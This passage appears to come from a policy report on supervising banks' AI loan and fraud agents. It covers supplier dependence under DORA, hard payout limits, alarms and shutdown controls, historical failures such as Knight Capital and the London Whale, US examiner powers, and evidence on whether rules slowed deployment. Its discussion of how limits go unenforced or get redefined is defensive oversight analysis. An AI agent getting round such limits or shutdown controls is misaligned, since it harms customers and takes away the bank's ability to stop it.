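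Operational and technology risk was already the weakest area in the previous year's review, with shortcomings in cybersecurity, outsourcing and business continuity, according to Management Solutions' *Supervisory Priorities for 2026*. The ECB (2025) told banks then to step up their efforts to fix weaknesses in cyber resilience and supplier arrangements. DORA had applied for less than a year at that point. Two poor reviews in a row suggest that many banks' exit plans would fail a test like June's. They don't prove that DORA has failed, because it also gives examiners more to check and so more faults to find.

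### Whether DORA limits dependence or records it

DORA sets no cap on how much a bank may rely on one supplier. The bank must consider whether a developer is hard to replace and weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but it may then decide that the best model is worth the risk. If its loan agent, fraud agent and thirty smaller systems all run on one developer's model, DORA requires the bank to record and assess this dependence, but not to reduce it.

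Decisions that make sense for each bank can also create a risk for all of them. Suppose 100 banks each keep two developers under contract, one in use and one on standby, and they all choose the same two. Each bank has a good exit plan, but if one developer fails, perhaps 50 banks will move their work to the other within a few days, and it may not have enough computers to serve them. A bank can't see this risk in its own register, but supervisors can because they collect all the registers. Their main response is to oversee the big suppliers more closely, which makes a failure less likely but doesn't make the banks less dependent on them.

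The argument that DORA limits a bank's dependence on its AI supplier rests on the required exit plan. A bank that really tests its plan has to maintain a second model, so it can refuse a price rise, an unwelcome new version or a bad contract clause. The requirement also gives the bank a reason to spend money on a standby it might otherwise cut. But DORA requires only that tests be sufficient, and a bank could interpret that as managers talking through the plan in a meeting. The duty limits dependence only where the bank or its supervisor insists on running real applications through the replacement.

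The strongest objection to asking banks for more is cost. A large bank can afford to pay two AI developers, but a small one might give up the agent or buy a finished product from a vendor that uses the same model for hundreds of banks. For the large bank in the example, supervisors could reasonably expect the standby model to decide some loans every day. They could also designate the main AI developers as critical once the registers show that banks rely on them for lending and fraud control. That would at least let an overseer inspect those developers.

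## Stopping an agent and enforcing the rules

A standby model protects the bank if its AI supplier fails, but if the agent itself starts doing damage, the bank has only minutes to react. If a fault made the loan agent approve every application at the maximum amount, the bank would pay out €20,000 about every 14 seconds, or €5 million an hour. Supervisors can press the bank to build controls beforehand and penalise it afterwards, but only the bank can stop the agent in time.

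### What has to be in place beforehand

The bank needs limits that the agent can't change, alarms that reach a person, a way to shut the agent down while still serving customers, a way to undo the agent's actions, and someone on duty with the authority to use these controls. The settings below are invented and assume that the loan agent normally approves 1,400 loans a day averaging €8,000, or about €1.4 million an hour, and that the fraud agent normally freezes 40 accounts an hour.

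| Control | Loan agent | Fraud agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | €2 million paid out an hour | 100 freezes an hour |
| Alarm | More than 79% of an hour's applications approved | Analysts lift far more freezes than usual |
| Shutdown | Payment software cuts off the agent, and loan officers take over | The agent loses its power to freeze, and the older score and fixed rules take over |
| Reversal | Payments wait an hour before they leave the bank | Analysts can find and lift every freeze from a chosen period |
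| Authority | Payments manager on duty | Head of the night shift |

With the hourly limit, the faulty loan agent would have to stop after 24 minutes. A limit of €40 million a day would be useless, because the agent would reach it only if it approved everything at the maximum. The payment software should count all money leaving the lending accounts, whichever system requested it. Payments above the limit should go to a person, because a busy hour could also exceed it. The fraud agent's limit is harder to set, because the bank may need more than 100 freezes an hour during a real attack. Above the limit, the agent could hold single payments instead of freezing whole accounts.

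A limit also has to block the action, because people ignore warnings. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion, but the trader clicked past a long list of warnings and the rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

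The threshold for the loan agent's alarm depends on how much its approval rate varies by chance. If the agent normally approves 70% of 250 applications an hour, the hourly rate typically varies by about three percentage points. An alarm set at 79% would go off by mistake roughly once every four months, which is rare enough for staff to take it seriously. It would catch an agent that approved every application, but not one that misread a few payslips.

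To stop an agent, the bank should withdraw its access to the payment system. Telling the language model to stop is unreliable because the model might misinterpret the instruction or have a payment request under way. The bank then has to hold the payments already in the queue, keep the logs, and give officers the half-finished applications. The officers could get through fewer than half of a normal day's applications, so the bank should decide in advance which applicants they serve first.

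Reversal works best before money leaves the bank. An instant euro payment arrives within ten seconds, and the bank may not be able to get it back without the recipient's cooperation. Delaying loan payouts by an hour would let staff cancel about 175 loans, but the bank would also have to hold the approval letters, because a letter may already bind it. If the fraud agent wrongly froze thousands of accounts, lifting all its freezes at once would also release the accounts of real thieves. Analysts could start with the accounts that the older fraud score rates as safe.

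The person on duty should be able to stop either agent without asking permission. Mistakenly stopping the loan agent for an hour delays about 250 decisions, which does much less harm than letting a faulty agent run. Mistakenly stopping the fraud agent is riskier because its replacement is cruder. The bank should rehearse both shutdowns and record the time from the alarm to the last payment or freeze.

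### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

Knight Capital, a large US share trading firm, lost about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the causes in an October 2013 order.

A technician installing Knight's new trading software had missed one of its eight servers. That server still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The function was supposed to stop trading once it filled a customer's order, but a software change in 2005 had disabled that check. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares that Knight didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

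The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls that blocked orders above preset capital limits. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no software enforced it. At the average rate that morning, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm had no procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to find the fault while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old function then started running on those servers as well. Cutting off the system's access to the market would have limited the damage even before anyone knew the cause.

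The rule covered Knight and required the right kind of control. But each firm designed its own controls and certified them every year, and no outsider had to check that the limits actually blocked orders. The SEC could act only afterwards, and its $12 million penalty was less than 3% of the loss. The loss hurt Knight far more than the penalty did. Investors had to rescue the firm within days, and it merged with a rival in 2013.

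In 2014, the SEC adopted stricter technology rules for exchanges and other market infrastructure, but they did not cover brokers like Knight. EU rules went further and, since January 2018, have required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. That requirement would cover an agent that traded shares for the bank. The AI Act will require a means of stopping the loan agent from December 2027, but neither rule covers the fraud agent.

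### The London Whale and a model that passed review

JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built positions in London so large that other traders called the trader behind them the London Whale.

The bank capped the office's value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day on all but the worst 5 days in 100. In January 2012, the office's positions pushed this figure over the limit. At the end of the month the bank approved a new model, which cut the figure from $132 million to $66 million. The office no longer had to reduce its positions to get back under the limit, and in the following weeks it made them much larger.

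Part of the drop came from an arithmetic error. To measure how much a rate had changed, a spreadsheet divided the difference between the old and new rates by their sum instead of their average. For a rate that moved from 2.0% to 2.2%, it would have given 0.2 ÷ 4.2, or about 4.8%, instead of 0.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 9.5%. Market movements therefore looked half as large as they were, and the portfolio looked safer.

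The Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued SR 11-7 about ten months before JPMorgan approved the model. The guidance covered the model and called for effective challenge. The bank's model review group knew that staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets, but approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it didn't do. The bank's own investigation found some evidence that pressure from the office had sped up the review.

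Supervisors missed it as well. According to a 2013 Senate investigation, the bank had told the OCC that a new model was coming and would lower the figure, and the OCC did not object. The bank's investment office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. US and British regulators fined it about $920 million in September 2013, and the US derivatives regulator added $100 million a month later. The OCC based its case mainly on unsafe or unsound practices, because failing to follow guidance was not in itself an offence.

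Afterwards, regulators made some expectations binding. The Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit, was finalized in December 2013 with a narrower exception for hedges of the kind the office claimed to be making. In 2014, the OCC adopted enforceable risk management standards for large banks. Crowell & Moring notes that these standards have not been amended, so they still apply to a large national bank that runs agents.

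The lending department, like JPMorgan's investment office, might get around a limit by changing how the bank measures it. For example, it could ask to exclude renewals of existing loans from the hourly payout total, and a faulty agent could then pay out renewals without limit. Someone outside the restricted department should have to approve any change to a limit, an alarm or the way the bank calculates either one.

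### What is known about failures of banks' own agents

Little is public about how banks' own agents have failed. The incidents in the Reuters report by Anand and colleagues involved agents from outside the banks. The security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents were involved in the breach of Hugging Face, an AI company.

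The closest public cases involve simpler systems that, unlike the loan agent, did not choose their own steps. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 call centre jobs that it had expected an AI voice assistant to make unnecessary. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that is not a bank, over claims that its automated underwriting disadvantaged some groups of applicants.

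This doesn't show that banks' agents are safe. US examiners' findings are confidential, and banks generally can't publish them. A US bank must tell its regulator within 36 hours about a computer security incident that seriously disrupts its business, but an agent misreading payslips for a week would probably not count. Incident reports under DORA go to supervisors, not the public.

Near misses are even harder for the public to see. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. Two employees missed the mistake, a third noticed it 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed it. Citigroup reported the mistake to its regulators, but the public learned of it only in February 2025, when the Financial Times reported it. A near miss caused by an AI agent could stay secret for just as long.

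The lack of public cases could also mean that banks haven't yet given agents much power, as the OCC's spring 2026 findings suggest. If so, we can learn little from the record about how autonomous lending would turn out. Supervisors could settle the question by publishing anonymous counts of agent failures and near misses alongside the number of agents in use.

### When a US examiner can insist

If an examiner finds that the loan agent has no enforced hourly limit and that nobody has tested its shutdown, the examiner's options depend on the OCC and FDIC's joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on 2 November.

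The most forceful response is a temporary cease-and-desist order, which takes effect before any hearing. To issue one, the agency must show that the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent, significantly reduce its assets or earnings, weaken its condition, or otherwise harm depositors. That would be hard to show for one loan agent at a large bank. An ordinary cease-and-desist order takes longer and requires an unsafe or unsound practice, a violation of law, or another ground listed in the statute.

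A matter requiring attention (MRA) obliges the bank to correct the problem. But failing to correct it isn't in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so the agency must still establish grounds for an order.

To issue an MRA over the missing limit, examiners would normally need to find both a departure from accepted standards of prudence and a reasonable expectation of material financial harm. The first condition is awkward to apply to new technology. Some commenters on the draft rule, including banks, asked what this condition would mean for emerging risks and novel activities, but the agencies declined to list accepted standards and left them to examiners' judgement. They added that a bank needn't adopt best practice. A bank could therefore argue that there are no accepted standards for stopping an agent yet, though an examiner could reply that automatic limits on payments are much older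 than agents.

An example in the rule could help the examiner with the second condition. The agencies accept that a serious risk of disruption through a bank's IT systems, for example from unsupported operating systems or poor patching, may in some cases be likely to cause material financial harm. They also consider whether other controls make up for a weakness. An agent that can pay out €5 million an hour with no working limit seems at least as dangerous as an unpatched server, but the rule doesn't mention agents, so an examiner would have to make that argument.

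If the examiner can't meet these conditions, they can only make a supervisory observation. The bank doesn't have to tell its board about it, and examiners may not track whether the bank acts on it. They also can't turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank ignored it several times. They would need new facts, such as a rise in the agent's payouts, that met the MRA standard. The observation can still count towards the bank's rating, which gives the bank some reason to respond.

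Supervisors can also act on violations of banking law, which don't require material financial harm. The agencies plan to reserve MRAs for substantive violations, which include those with more than a minimal effect on customers, financial or not. The rule names the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act as banking-related laws, and these seem to apply to faulty refusals and some payment errors. But a footnote rules out MRAs for breaches of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) supervises those banks' compliance with it. An OCC examiner who discovered that a large bank's agent gave applicants false reasons for refusal would therefore have to rely on the CFPB to act. In April 2025, the CFPB's leadership told staff to halve the number of examinations.

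According to Crowell & Moring, the OCC's revised manuals also make "lookbacks", in which a bank searches old files for customers it has harmed, the exception. To require one after a bank stops a faulty agent, an examiner needs specified grounds, such as substantial consumer harm, and a senior official's approval. If the fraud agent had wrongly frozen accounts for a year, finding the customers who never complained might depend on that approval.

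The OCC must also close an MRA once the bank has made and validated the correction, without waiting to see if it lasts. This makes sense for a missing document, but a correction to an agent may work on one version of the language model and fail on the next. If the fault recurs, examiners must label it a repeat, which invites stronger action.

### The dispute over the threshold

The agencies' reasons for the new standard are defensible. The head of the OCC, Jonathan Gould, calls it a "return to risk-based supervision" (OCC, 2026). The OCC expects that issuing fewer MRAs will save the 986 institutions it supervises more than $100 million a year in total, partly because they will hire fewer consultants, who charge up to $1,200 an hour. That is an average of about $100,000 per institution, though large banks would presumably save much more than small ones.

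Five senators had objected to the draft in a February letter to the two agencies (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They argued that examiners would have to wait until harm was "likely" and could no longer use their tools to deal with problems early, and that the draft didn't make clear how to judge whether harm was "material". They also argued that the standard conflicted with the law, because Congress had put such conditions on certain powers in the same section of the statute and not on others. In June, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, linked the issue to AI. In a letter to the Treasury secretary, also published by the committee, she wrote that the government had slashed the examiner workforce while AI was making cyberattacks more dangerous.

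In October, according to Law360, Warren urged the regulators to scrap the new policies because they could hinder the oversight needed to stay ahead of growing AI-enabled risks.

The agencies had answered the general objection in August, arguing that examiners could still act early. Their example was Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. They said that during 2022 examiners could have considered a sharp rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable, and that the bank's vulnerability to one could have justified an MRA. The agencies also rejected the claim that weak policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble, saying that critics hadn't demonstrated the link and that it didn't match supervisors' experience. They conceded that the new standard could delay the discovery of risks, leading to higher losses or even a bank failure, but considered this unlikely.

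The Silicon Valley Bank case is a poor guide to supervising agents. An examiner could estimate from the bank's accounts what a rise in interest rates would cost it, but the danger from the loan agent doesn't appear in any account until borrowers default. Until then, the evidence is test results, logs and records of shutdown drills. If examiners treat these as mere documentation, they may lack the objective facts that the rule requires for an MRA.

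The critics overstate their case if they mean that more findings about paperwork would make agents safer, since JPMorgan's model was approved after a formal review. The critics' objection is stronger for controls such as Knight's limit, where the lack of enforcement cost nothing until the morning the limit was needed. Without changing the rule, the agencies could address much of this objection by telling examiners that an untested limit on an agent that moves money is comparable to an unpatched server.

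### Other authorities that can act

The Federal Reserve's policy reserves formal findings for weaknesses with a "significant probability of significant harm". Because this policy is guidance, it is easier for the Federal Reserve to change than a regulation is for the other agencies.

Crowell & Moring note that a state examiner may issue a formal finding on facts that a federal examiner would record as an observation. New York's regulator supervises some of the largest US banking groups through their state-chartered banks. But national banks have no state bank supervisor, so state examiners can do little about a loan agent at one.

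A bank's officers and directors are also more exposed to enforcement than the bank itself. The agencies dropped a plan to apply the new definition to individuals because one person's conduct would rarely cause material harm to a large bank. Officers and directors still face the older test, which covers conduct that creates an abnormal risk of loss. In principle, a regulator could pursue an executive who released an agent without a working limit, even if the regulator couldn't show that this was likely to cause the bank material harm.

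In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) can act earlier. It can restrict a bank's business without first forecasting a material loss if it determines that the bank's arrangements don't ensure sound management of its risks. Data protection authorities can also ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. Italy's authority used such a power against ChatGPT in March 2023. A ban may be the most direct way to halt the fraud agent, which the AI Act doesn't classify as high-risk. But it could leave customers less protected against thieves, so an authority would probably want the bank's replacement system ready first.

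### The questions of autumn 2026

US regulators' questions to banks have become more specific. Two people told Anand and colleagues that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI. Three people said the questions covered Chinese-developed technology, the use of agents in cyber defence, and whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banking and markets within six months.

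Supervision isn't tightening steadily. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks in May so that the banks could strengthen their defences against the latest AI models. The regulators evidently thought the examinations would occupy staff the banks needed for that work. In June, Senator Mark Warner asked the Treasury how it was working with the banking agencies on the risks of AI models and their "agentic capabilities" (Warner, 2026). In September, Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, argued that banks' boards and managers should take an active part in preventing cyber incidents, but that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity, Campbell reports.

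An examiner would learn more by asking when staff last shut down the loan agent without warning, how long it took, how many payments left the bank in the meantime, and who gave the order than by asking whether the bank can control its agents. Almost any bank will say yes to the general question. The examiner could also ask to watch the payment software block a test payment above the hourly limit. A bank with working controls could answer in an afternoon. If a bank doesn't have these records, the examiner may be able to issue only an observation, but the bank's managers would at least learn that they don't know whether they can stop the agent.

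## How much the rules have slowed deployment

Audit clauses, validation and examiners' questions all take time that a bank could spend releasing agents. How much the rules have held back deployment is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what banks would be running without them. The best available evidence comes from surveys of banks and the two occasions in 2026 when authorities loosened a rule and banks had a chance to respond.

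### What banks run today

Nearly every large bank in the euro area uses AI in some form, according to the ECB's November figures. Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not* that banks are adding generative AI mainly in IT operations, document analysis and front-line work such as customer support. But the share of banks that use AI is a poor measure of how much they use agents, because a bank with a single machine-learning fraud score counts as a user.

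The most useful official figures on agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that AI adoption had reached 86%. It was 75% in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% in 2022. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of Financial Times reporting, 80% of the firms had deployed agents, but only 2% had given them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms, and even if the sample were random, the true share could be as high as 7%.

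Other surveys give very different figures for agents. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers 203 fintechs (young technology-based financial firms) and 149 traditional financial institutions. Of these, 23% had deployed agents and another 29% were running pilots. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, and more than half of the firms were based in emerging and developing economies. Growth during 2026 may explain part of the gap with the British figure. Firms may also understand the word "agent" differently, since a firm whose chatbot can search its policy manuals could truthfully report having deployed an agent.

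In the United States, 84% of the 150 senior banking decision-makers surveyed by nCino in March and April 2026 described their use of AI as enterprise-wide (TechNode Global, 2026). nCino sells AI agents to banks, so it benefits from the impression that many banks are buying them.

| Source | When | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025 to January 2026 | 352 financial firms worldwide | 23% had deployed agents, 29% were piloting them |
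| Machado | Speech of February 2026 | Large banks under European supervision | More than 85% used some AI |
| TechNode Global | March and April 2026 | 150 US banking decision-makers | 84% used AI across the enterprise |
| Bank of England | Published October 2026 | About 100 UK financial firms | 80% had deployed agents, 2% with high autonomy |

### Agents that draft and agents that act

Agents made up 31% of the new AI uses that 50 large banks made public in the first quarter of 2026, up from 15% in the quarter before, according to Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026). Most of these agents were in product and service operations. Banks choose what to announce, though, and their press releases rarely state what an agent can do without a person.

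A few live systems work close to customers' money. ING, a Dutch bank, had mortgage agents in early production in the Netherlands and Germany by May, according to the newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026). *Agents of Change* (2026), from the industry body techUK, reports that agents detect fraud in working contact centres. Neither account makes clear whether the agents can approve a mortgage or block a payment by themselves. A mortgage agent that gathers documents for an underwriter would be far less risky than the invented loan agent, but both would count as "agentic lending" in a survey.

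JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said in the autumn that most uses of AI in finance involved limited autonomy. But she said agents were beginning to take more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

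The loan agent that pays out €40 million a day would therefore be among the 2%. Rules don't seem to have kept banks from using agents, so any effect is more likely to be on how much power banks give them.

### Where regulation ranks among the obstacles

The Cambridge team asked firms what made it hard for them to adopt AI. It asked AI vendors the same question about their clients, and regulators about their own use of AI. Respondents could name several obstacles. The table shows the share of each group that named each one, with a dash where an obstacle was outside the group's top six.

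| Obstacle | Financial firms | AI vendors | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | 41% | 30% | 47% |
| Data | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Money and resources | 29% | – | – |
| Technology and infrastructure | 28% | 45% | 45% |
| Measuring the returns | 24% | 32% | – |
| Law and regulation | 23% | 24% | 35% |

Law and regulation came sixth among financial firms' answers, and more than three quarters of the firms didn't name it at all. Regulators named it more often than the firms did.

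The 23% figure may understate how much rules slow deployment. A bank that can't hire enough people to validate its models would report a shortage of skilled staff, even if it needs some of those people only to satisfy supervisors. The figure also covers AI in general, and a bank might answer differently about an agent that pays out loans. Clearer regulatory guidance was among the top priorities of 69% of the firms, so many may find the rules unclear without considering them a serious obstacle.

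Unreliable output is not among the six obstacles, but when firms were asked separately about risk, 70% named false or unreliable output and 55% named the loss of human oversight. A bank that distrusts an agent's output will keep the agent away from payments whatever the rules allow. Agents failed often in Rupawalla's simulated banks, so that distrust is reasonable, and a careful bank would choose low autonomy even without a supervisor.

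### The industry's case

Banks' own lobbying gives more reason to think the rules slow deployment. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents US retail banks, told the White House's science and technology office that SR 11-7, the model risk guidance then in force, was an "effective foundation" that needed clarification rather than a comprehensive overhaul. It said banks didn't know how far the guidance applied to AI or how much review a low-risk tool needed, and that this uncertainty could lead them to delay or avoid useful tools.

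The association wanted the agencies to state that some AI isn't a model and that the lowest-risk models may not need independent review. The guidance called for information about how a vendor built and tested its model, and the association said a mid-sized bank has little power to get this from a large AI company. It also said examiners sometimes criticised a bank's governance even where no harmful output had occurred or was likely, while nonbanks typically faced scrutiny only for violations of law.

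These mechanisms are plausible, but the association doesn't name a delayed product or estimate the length of any delay when it discusses the guidance. The White House had asked which rules hindered AI, so respondents had little reason to mention their own old computers. Banks benefit from lighter rules, and managers are more comfortable blaming a regulator than a failed data project. The association also wanted the guidance to apply to nonbanks, which could mean that it valued the guidance or that it wanted competitors to bear the same burden.

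At roundtables in late 2025, firms in Britain told the Bank of England that their own cautious risk staff and traditional validation methods were slowing AI projects. Risk staff are cautious partly because they try to anticipate what examiners will want. Their caution can also outlast the rule that prompted it, since staff used to annual validation, for example, will not drop it as soon as an agency publishes a clarification.

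### US banks before and after April 2026

If US model risk guidance was the main thing slowing deployment, then once it stopped covering agents on 17 April, the number of agents at US banks should have grown faster than before. It should also have grown faster than the number at British banks, whose own guidance still covers language models, and faster than the number of traditional credit and fraud scores, which the US guidance still covers.

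The evidence doesn't show this pattern, but it is too thin to rule it out. The doubling that Evident recorded came in the first quarter, before the agencies acted. The OCC's spring assessment found that banks were still mostly using productivity and customer service tools. In November, seven months after the exclusion, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were still leaving trading decisions to people.

The trading example offers a better comparison than the dates. Citadel and Bridgewater, two large investment firms that are not banks, have the same restriction as JPMorgan, according to 凤凰网. The bank guidance never applied to them, so their caution must have another cause, such as securities rules or the fear of losing money. That cause probably influences JPMorgan too.

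Two things could hide a real effect of the exclusion. A bank that began work on an agent in late April, and needed the same five months that the invented bank would need for a replacement model, would have gone live in late September at the earliest, so a survey published in October is unlikely to have caught it. Models also improved over the same period, which would lead banks to deploy more agents even if the guidance had not changed.

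Banks may also have anticipated the change. Their lobby groups had been asking for it since at least October 2025, and a bank that expected looser guidance could have started early, in which case the exclusion explains some of the first-quarter jump. In July the Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman argued that banks should decide their own best uses for new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*), but examiners were asking more questions about AI than before, so a bank's lawyers might reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

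### EU banks before and after July 2026

The EU's postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties took effect on 27 July. Because the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk and exempts fraud detection, the delay allows a slightly sharper test of whether the Act slowed deployment at banks. If it did, lending systems should have lagged behind fraud systems before the delay and started to catch up after it.

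AI deployment in lending lagged behind fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. According to the ECB, the credit-scoring group made up about 67% of the large banks that reported having AI credit scoring in production, while the fraud-detection group made up about 26% of those that reported having AI fraud detection in production. That implies that, of around 110 large banks, roughly 15 had AI credit scoring in production and 38 had AI fraud detection.

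But there are good reasons for the gap that have nothing to do with the Act. A bank usually learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, while a loan may take a year or more to default, so a fraud model is much quicker to train and correct. Supervisors must also approve any credit model banks use to calculate their capital requirements. Still, the banks in the workshops were preparing for the Act and unsure what it required, which probably slowed some projects. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from such a small sample.

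Lending systems show no sign yet of catching up. ECB research of 18 November found growing use of AI in credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management alike, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Much of the underlying data may predate July.

The date the delay became law is also an imprecise cutoff, because the Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, giving banks eight months' notice. ING's mortgage agents were live before the delay became law, but the newsletter that mentioned them was already reporting the new deadline. ING may have been relying on the delay, or it may never have regarded the Act as an obstacle.

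The delay could speed up or slow down deployment. Systems in service before the deadline are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. A bank that was hurrying to release a loan agent before August 2026 could therefore relax once the deadline moved to December 2027. A drop in new lending agents in autumn 2026 would then result from looser rules, and a rush in late 2027 from the approach of stricter ones. Counting agents before and after July can't separate this effect from the ordinary burden of compliance. Supervisors could provide better evidence by publishing the typical time from a bank's first proposal to release for each type of agent.

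### Fintechs, and banks of different sizes

Comparing banks with more lightly supervised firms avoids the problem of dates. In the Cambridge survey, 47% of fintechs were at an advanced stage of AI adoption in general, against 30% of traditional institutions. The gap was smaller for agents, which 33% of fintechs were piloting, against 24% of traditional institutions, and 25% had deployed, against 23%. The survey therefore gives little evidence that regulation has slowed the deployment of agents. With samples of this size, even the nine-point gap in pilots could be due to chance.

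Rules that require approval before release should slow projects mostly between the pilot and the release. The figures show no such effect. Among institutions that had at least begun a pilot, 43% of fintechs and 48% of traditional institutions had gone on to deploy an agent. Traditional institutions start fewer projects but seem to deploy about the same share of them. Rules may discourage them from starting, or older computer systems may hold them back. In October 2025 the ECB treated such systems as one of the disadvantages that established banks face against fintechs. Data problems fit the second explanation, since 49% of traditional institutions named them as an obstacle, compared with 34% of fintechs.

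The comparison is rough because the traditional group includes insurers and other firms that bank rules don't cover, and some fintechs hold their own licences. A survey also can't show whether the two groups would let an agent do the same things with customers' money.

Larger firms are supervised more closely, yet they use agents more. In the Cambridge survey, 57% of firms with at least 50 employees were piloting or running agents, compared with 47% of smaller firms. Finance was also ahead of less regulated industries in adopting AI. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI in early 2025, compared with 16% across the economy.

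These comparisons suggest that regulation isn't the main thing slowing deployment, but they don't show that it is harmless. Much of the cost of a review is fixed, so it is a heavier burden for small banks. Suppose that contracts, testing and documentation for a loan agent cost €300,000 in the first year. For the invented bank, with about 730,000 applications a year, that is 41 cents per application. For a small bank with 20 applications a day, it is €41. The small bank might sensibly give up the project, and a survey would record the reason as a lack of money rather than regulation.

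### Delay that finds faults, and delay that fills files

Even a precise estimate of the delay would not show whether the rules were worthwhile, because a month spent discovering that an agent pays the wrong people has a different value from a month waiting for a signature.

Of the 13 banks in the supervisors' workshops, about half had set up dedicated AI policies or committees, but only a few reported effectively applying data management standards to their models. Writing a policy takes staff time, and it can't help uncover faults if nobody applies it to the data. But the workshops themselves revealed that a few banks lacked full insight into how their models reached results.

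The Consumer Bankers Association's complaint about examiners is harder to classify. The association objects when examiners criticize governance that has caused no harm, and in some cases the criticism was probably about a missing form. But as Knight Capital's unenforced limit showed, the absence of harm proves little about a control that a firm rarely needs. An examiner would have been right to delay Knight's new software for a day to test whether the limit blocked an order, even though the delay would have looked pedantic.

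A bank can sort its own delays by recording how long each step took and what it changed. An invented log for the loan agent might look like this.

| Step | Weeks | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| List the agent's permissions and rank it | 2 | Staff found that it could pay into any account, and removed that access |
| Wait for the committee's monthly meeting | 4 | Nothing |
| Test it on 3,000 applications | 2 | Staff found that it read yearly income as monthly income |
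| Copy the results into three departments' templates | 3 | Nothing |
| Shadow stage | 1 | Officers found that it rejected applicants instead of asking for missing pages |
| Limited stage | 6 | Staff found no new faults |

The limited stage was useful even though it found no errors. It would have stopped the release if the loans had gone wrong, and 4,200 loans without an error would be evidence of a low error rate if enough time had passed for errors to surface. The copying and the waiting took seven of the 18 weeks and could not have led to a refusal, whatever the state of the agent.

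If the agent was to replace 30 officers at €60,000 each a year, the seven-week delay cost the bank about €240,000. Delay can also hurt customers, most obviously when it holds up a better fraud system. Montagner (2026) suggests in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks* that the greatest risk for European banks may be the innovations they don't pursue. The two weeks of testing cost about €70,000 by the same measure. But if the income error had led to 20 wrongly approved loans a day, averaging €8,000 each, the bank would have lent €160,000 in error on the first day.

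Supervisors can cut the first kind of delay without affecting the second. Germany's regulator, BaFin, is replacing annual IT audits with shorter, more frequent inspections, according to AI Pulse Daily Brief. That would suit agents, whose models change several times a year, if inspectors use the visits to watch the controls operate. A bank can also shorten the delay by letting a named executive approve an agent as soon as the test results arrive, rather than at a meeting four weeks later.

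## Whether risk moves to less regulated firms

A bank may spend 18 weeks getting its AI loan agent through review while another company offers the same loans after a few days of testing. If borrowers go to that company, the bank's checks protect only the people who stay. Economists use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for firms moving an activity to where the rules are lighter.

### Five routes around a bank's checks

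The table shows what happens to the checks described so far when someone other than a large bank runs the agent. In the first four rows, the agent decides consumer loans.

| Who runs the agent | What still applies | What falls away or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Nonbank lender | EU AI Act and GDPR, US fair lending law and refusal notices, state licences | US model risk guidance, OCC and FDIC findings, bank capital rules, usually DORA |
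| Fintech working through a small partner bank | All the rules that bind the bank | The bank's knowledge of what the agent does |
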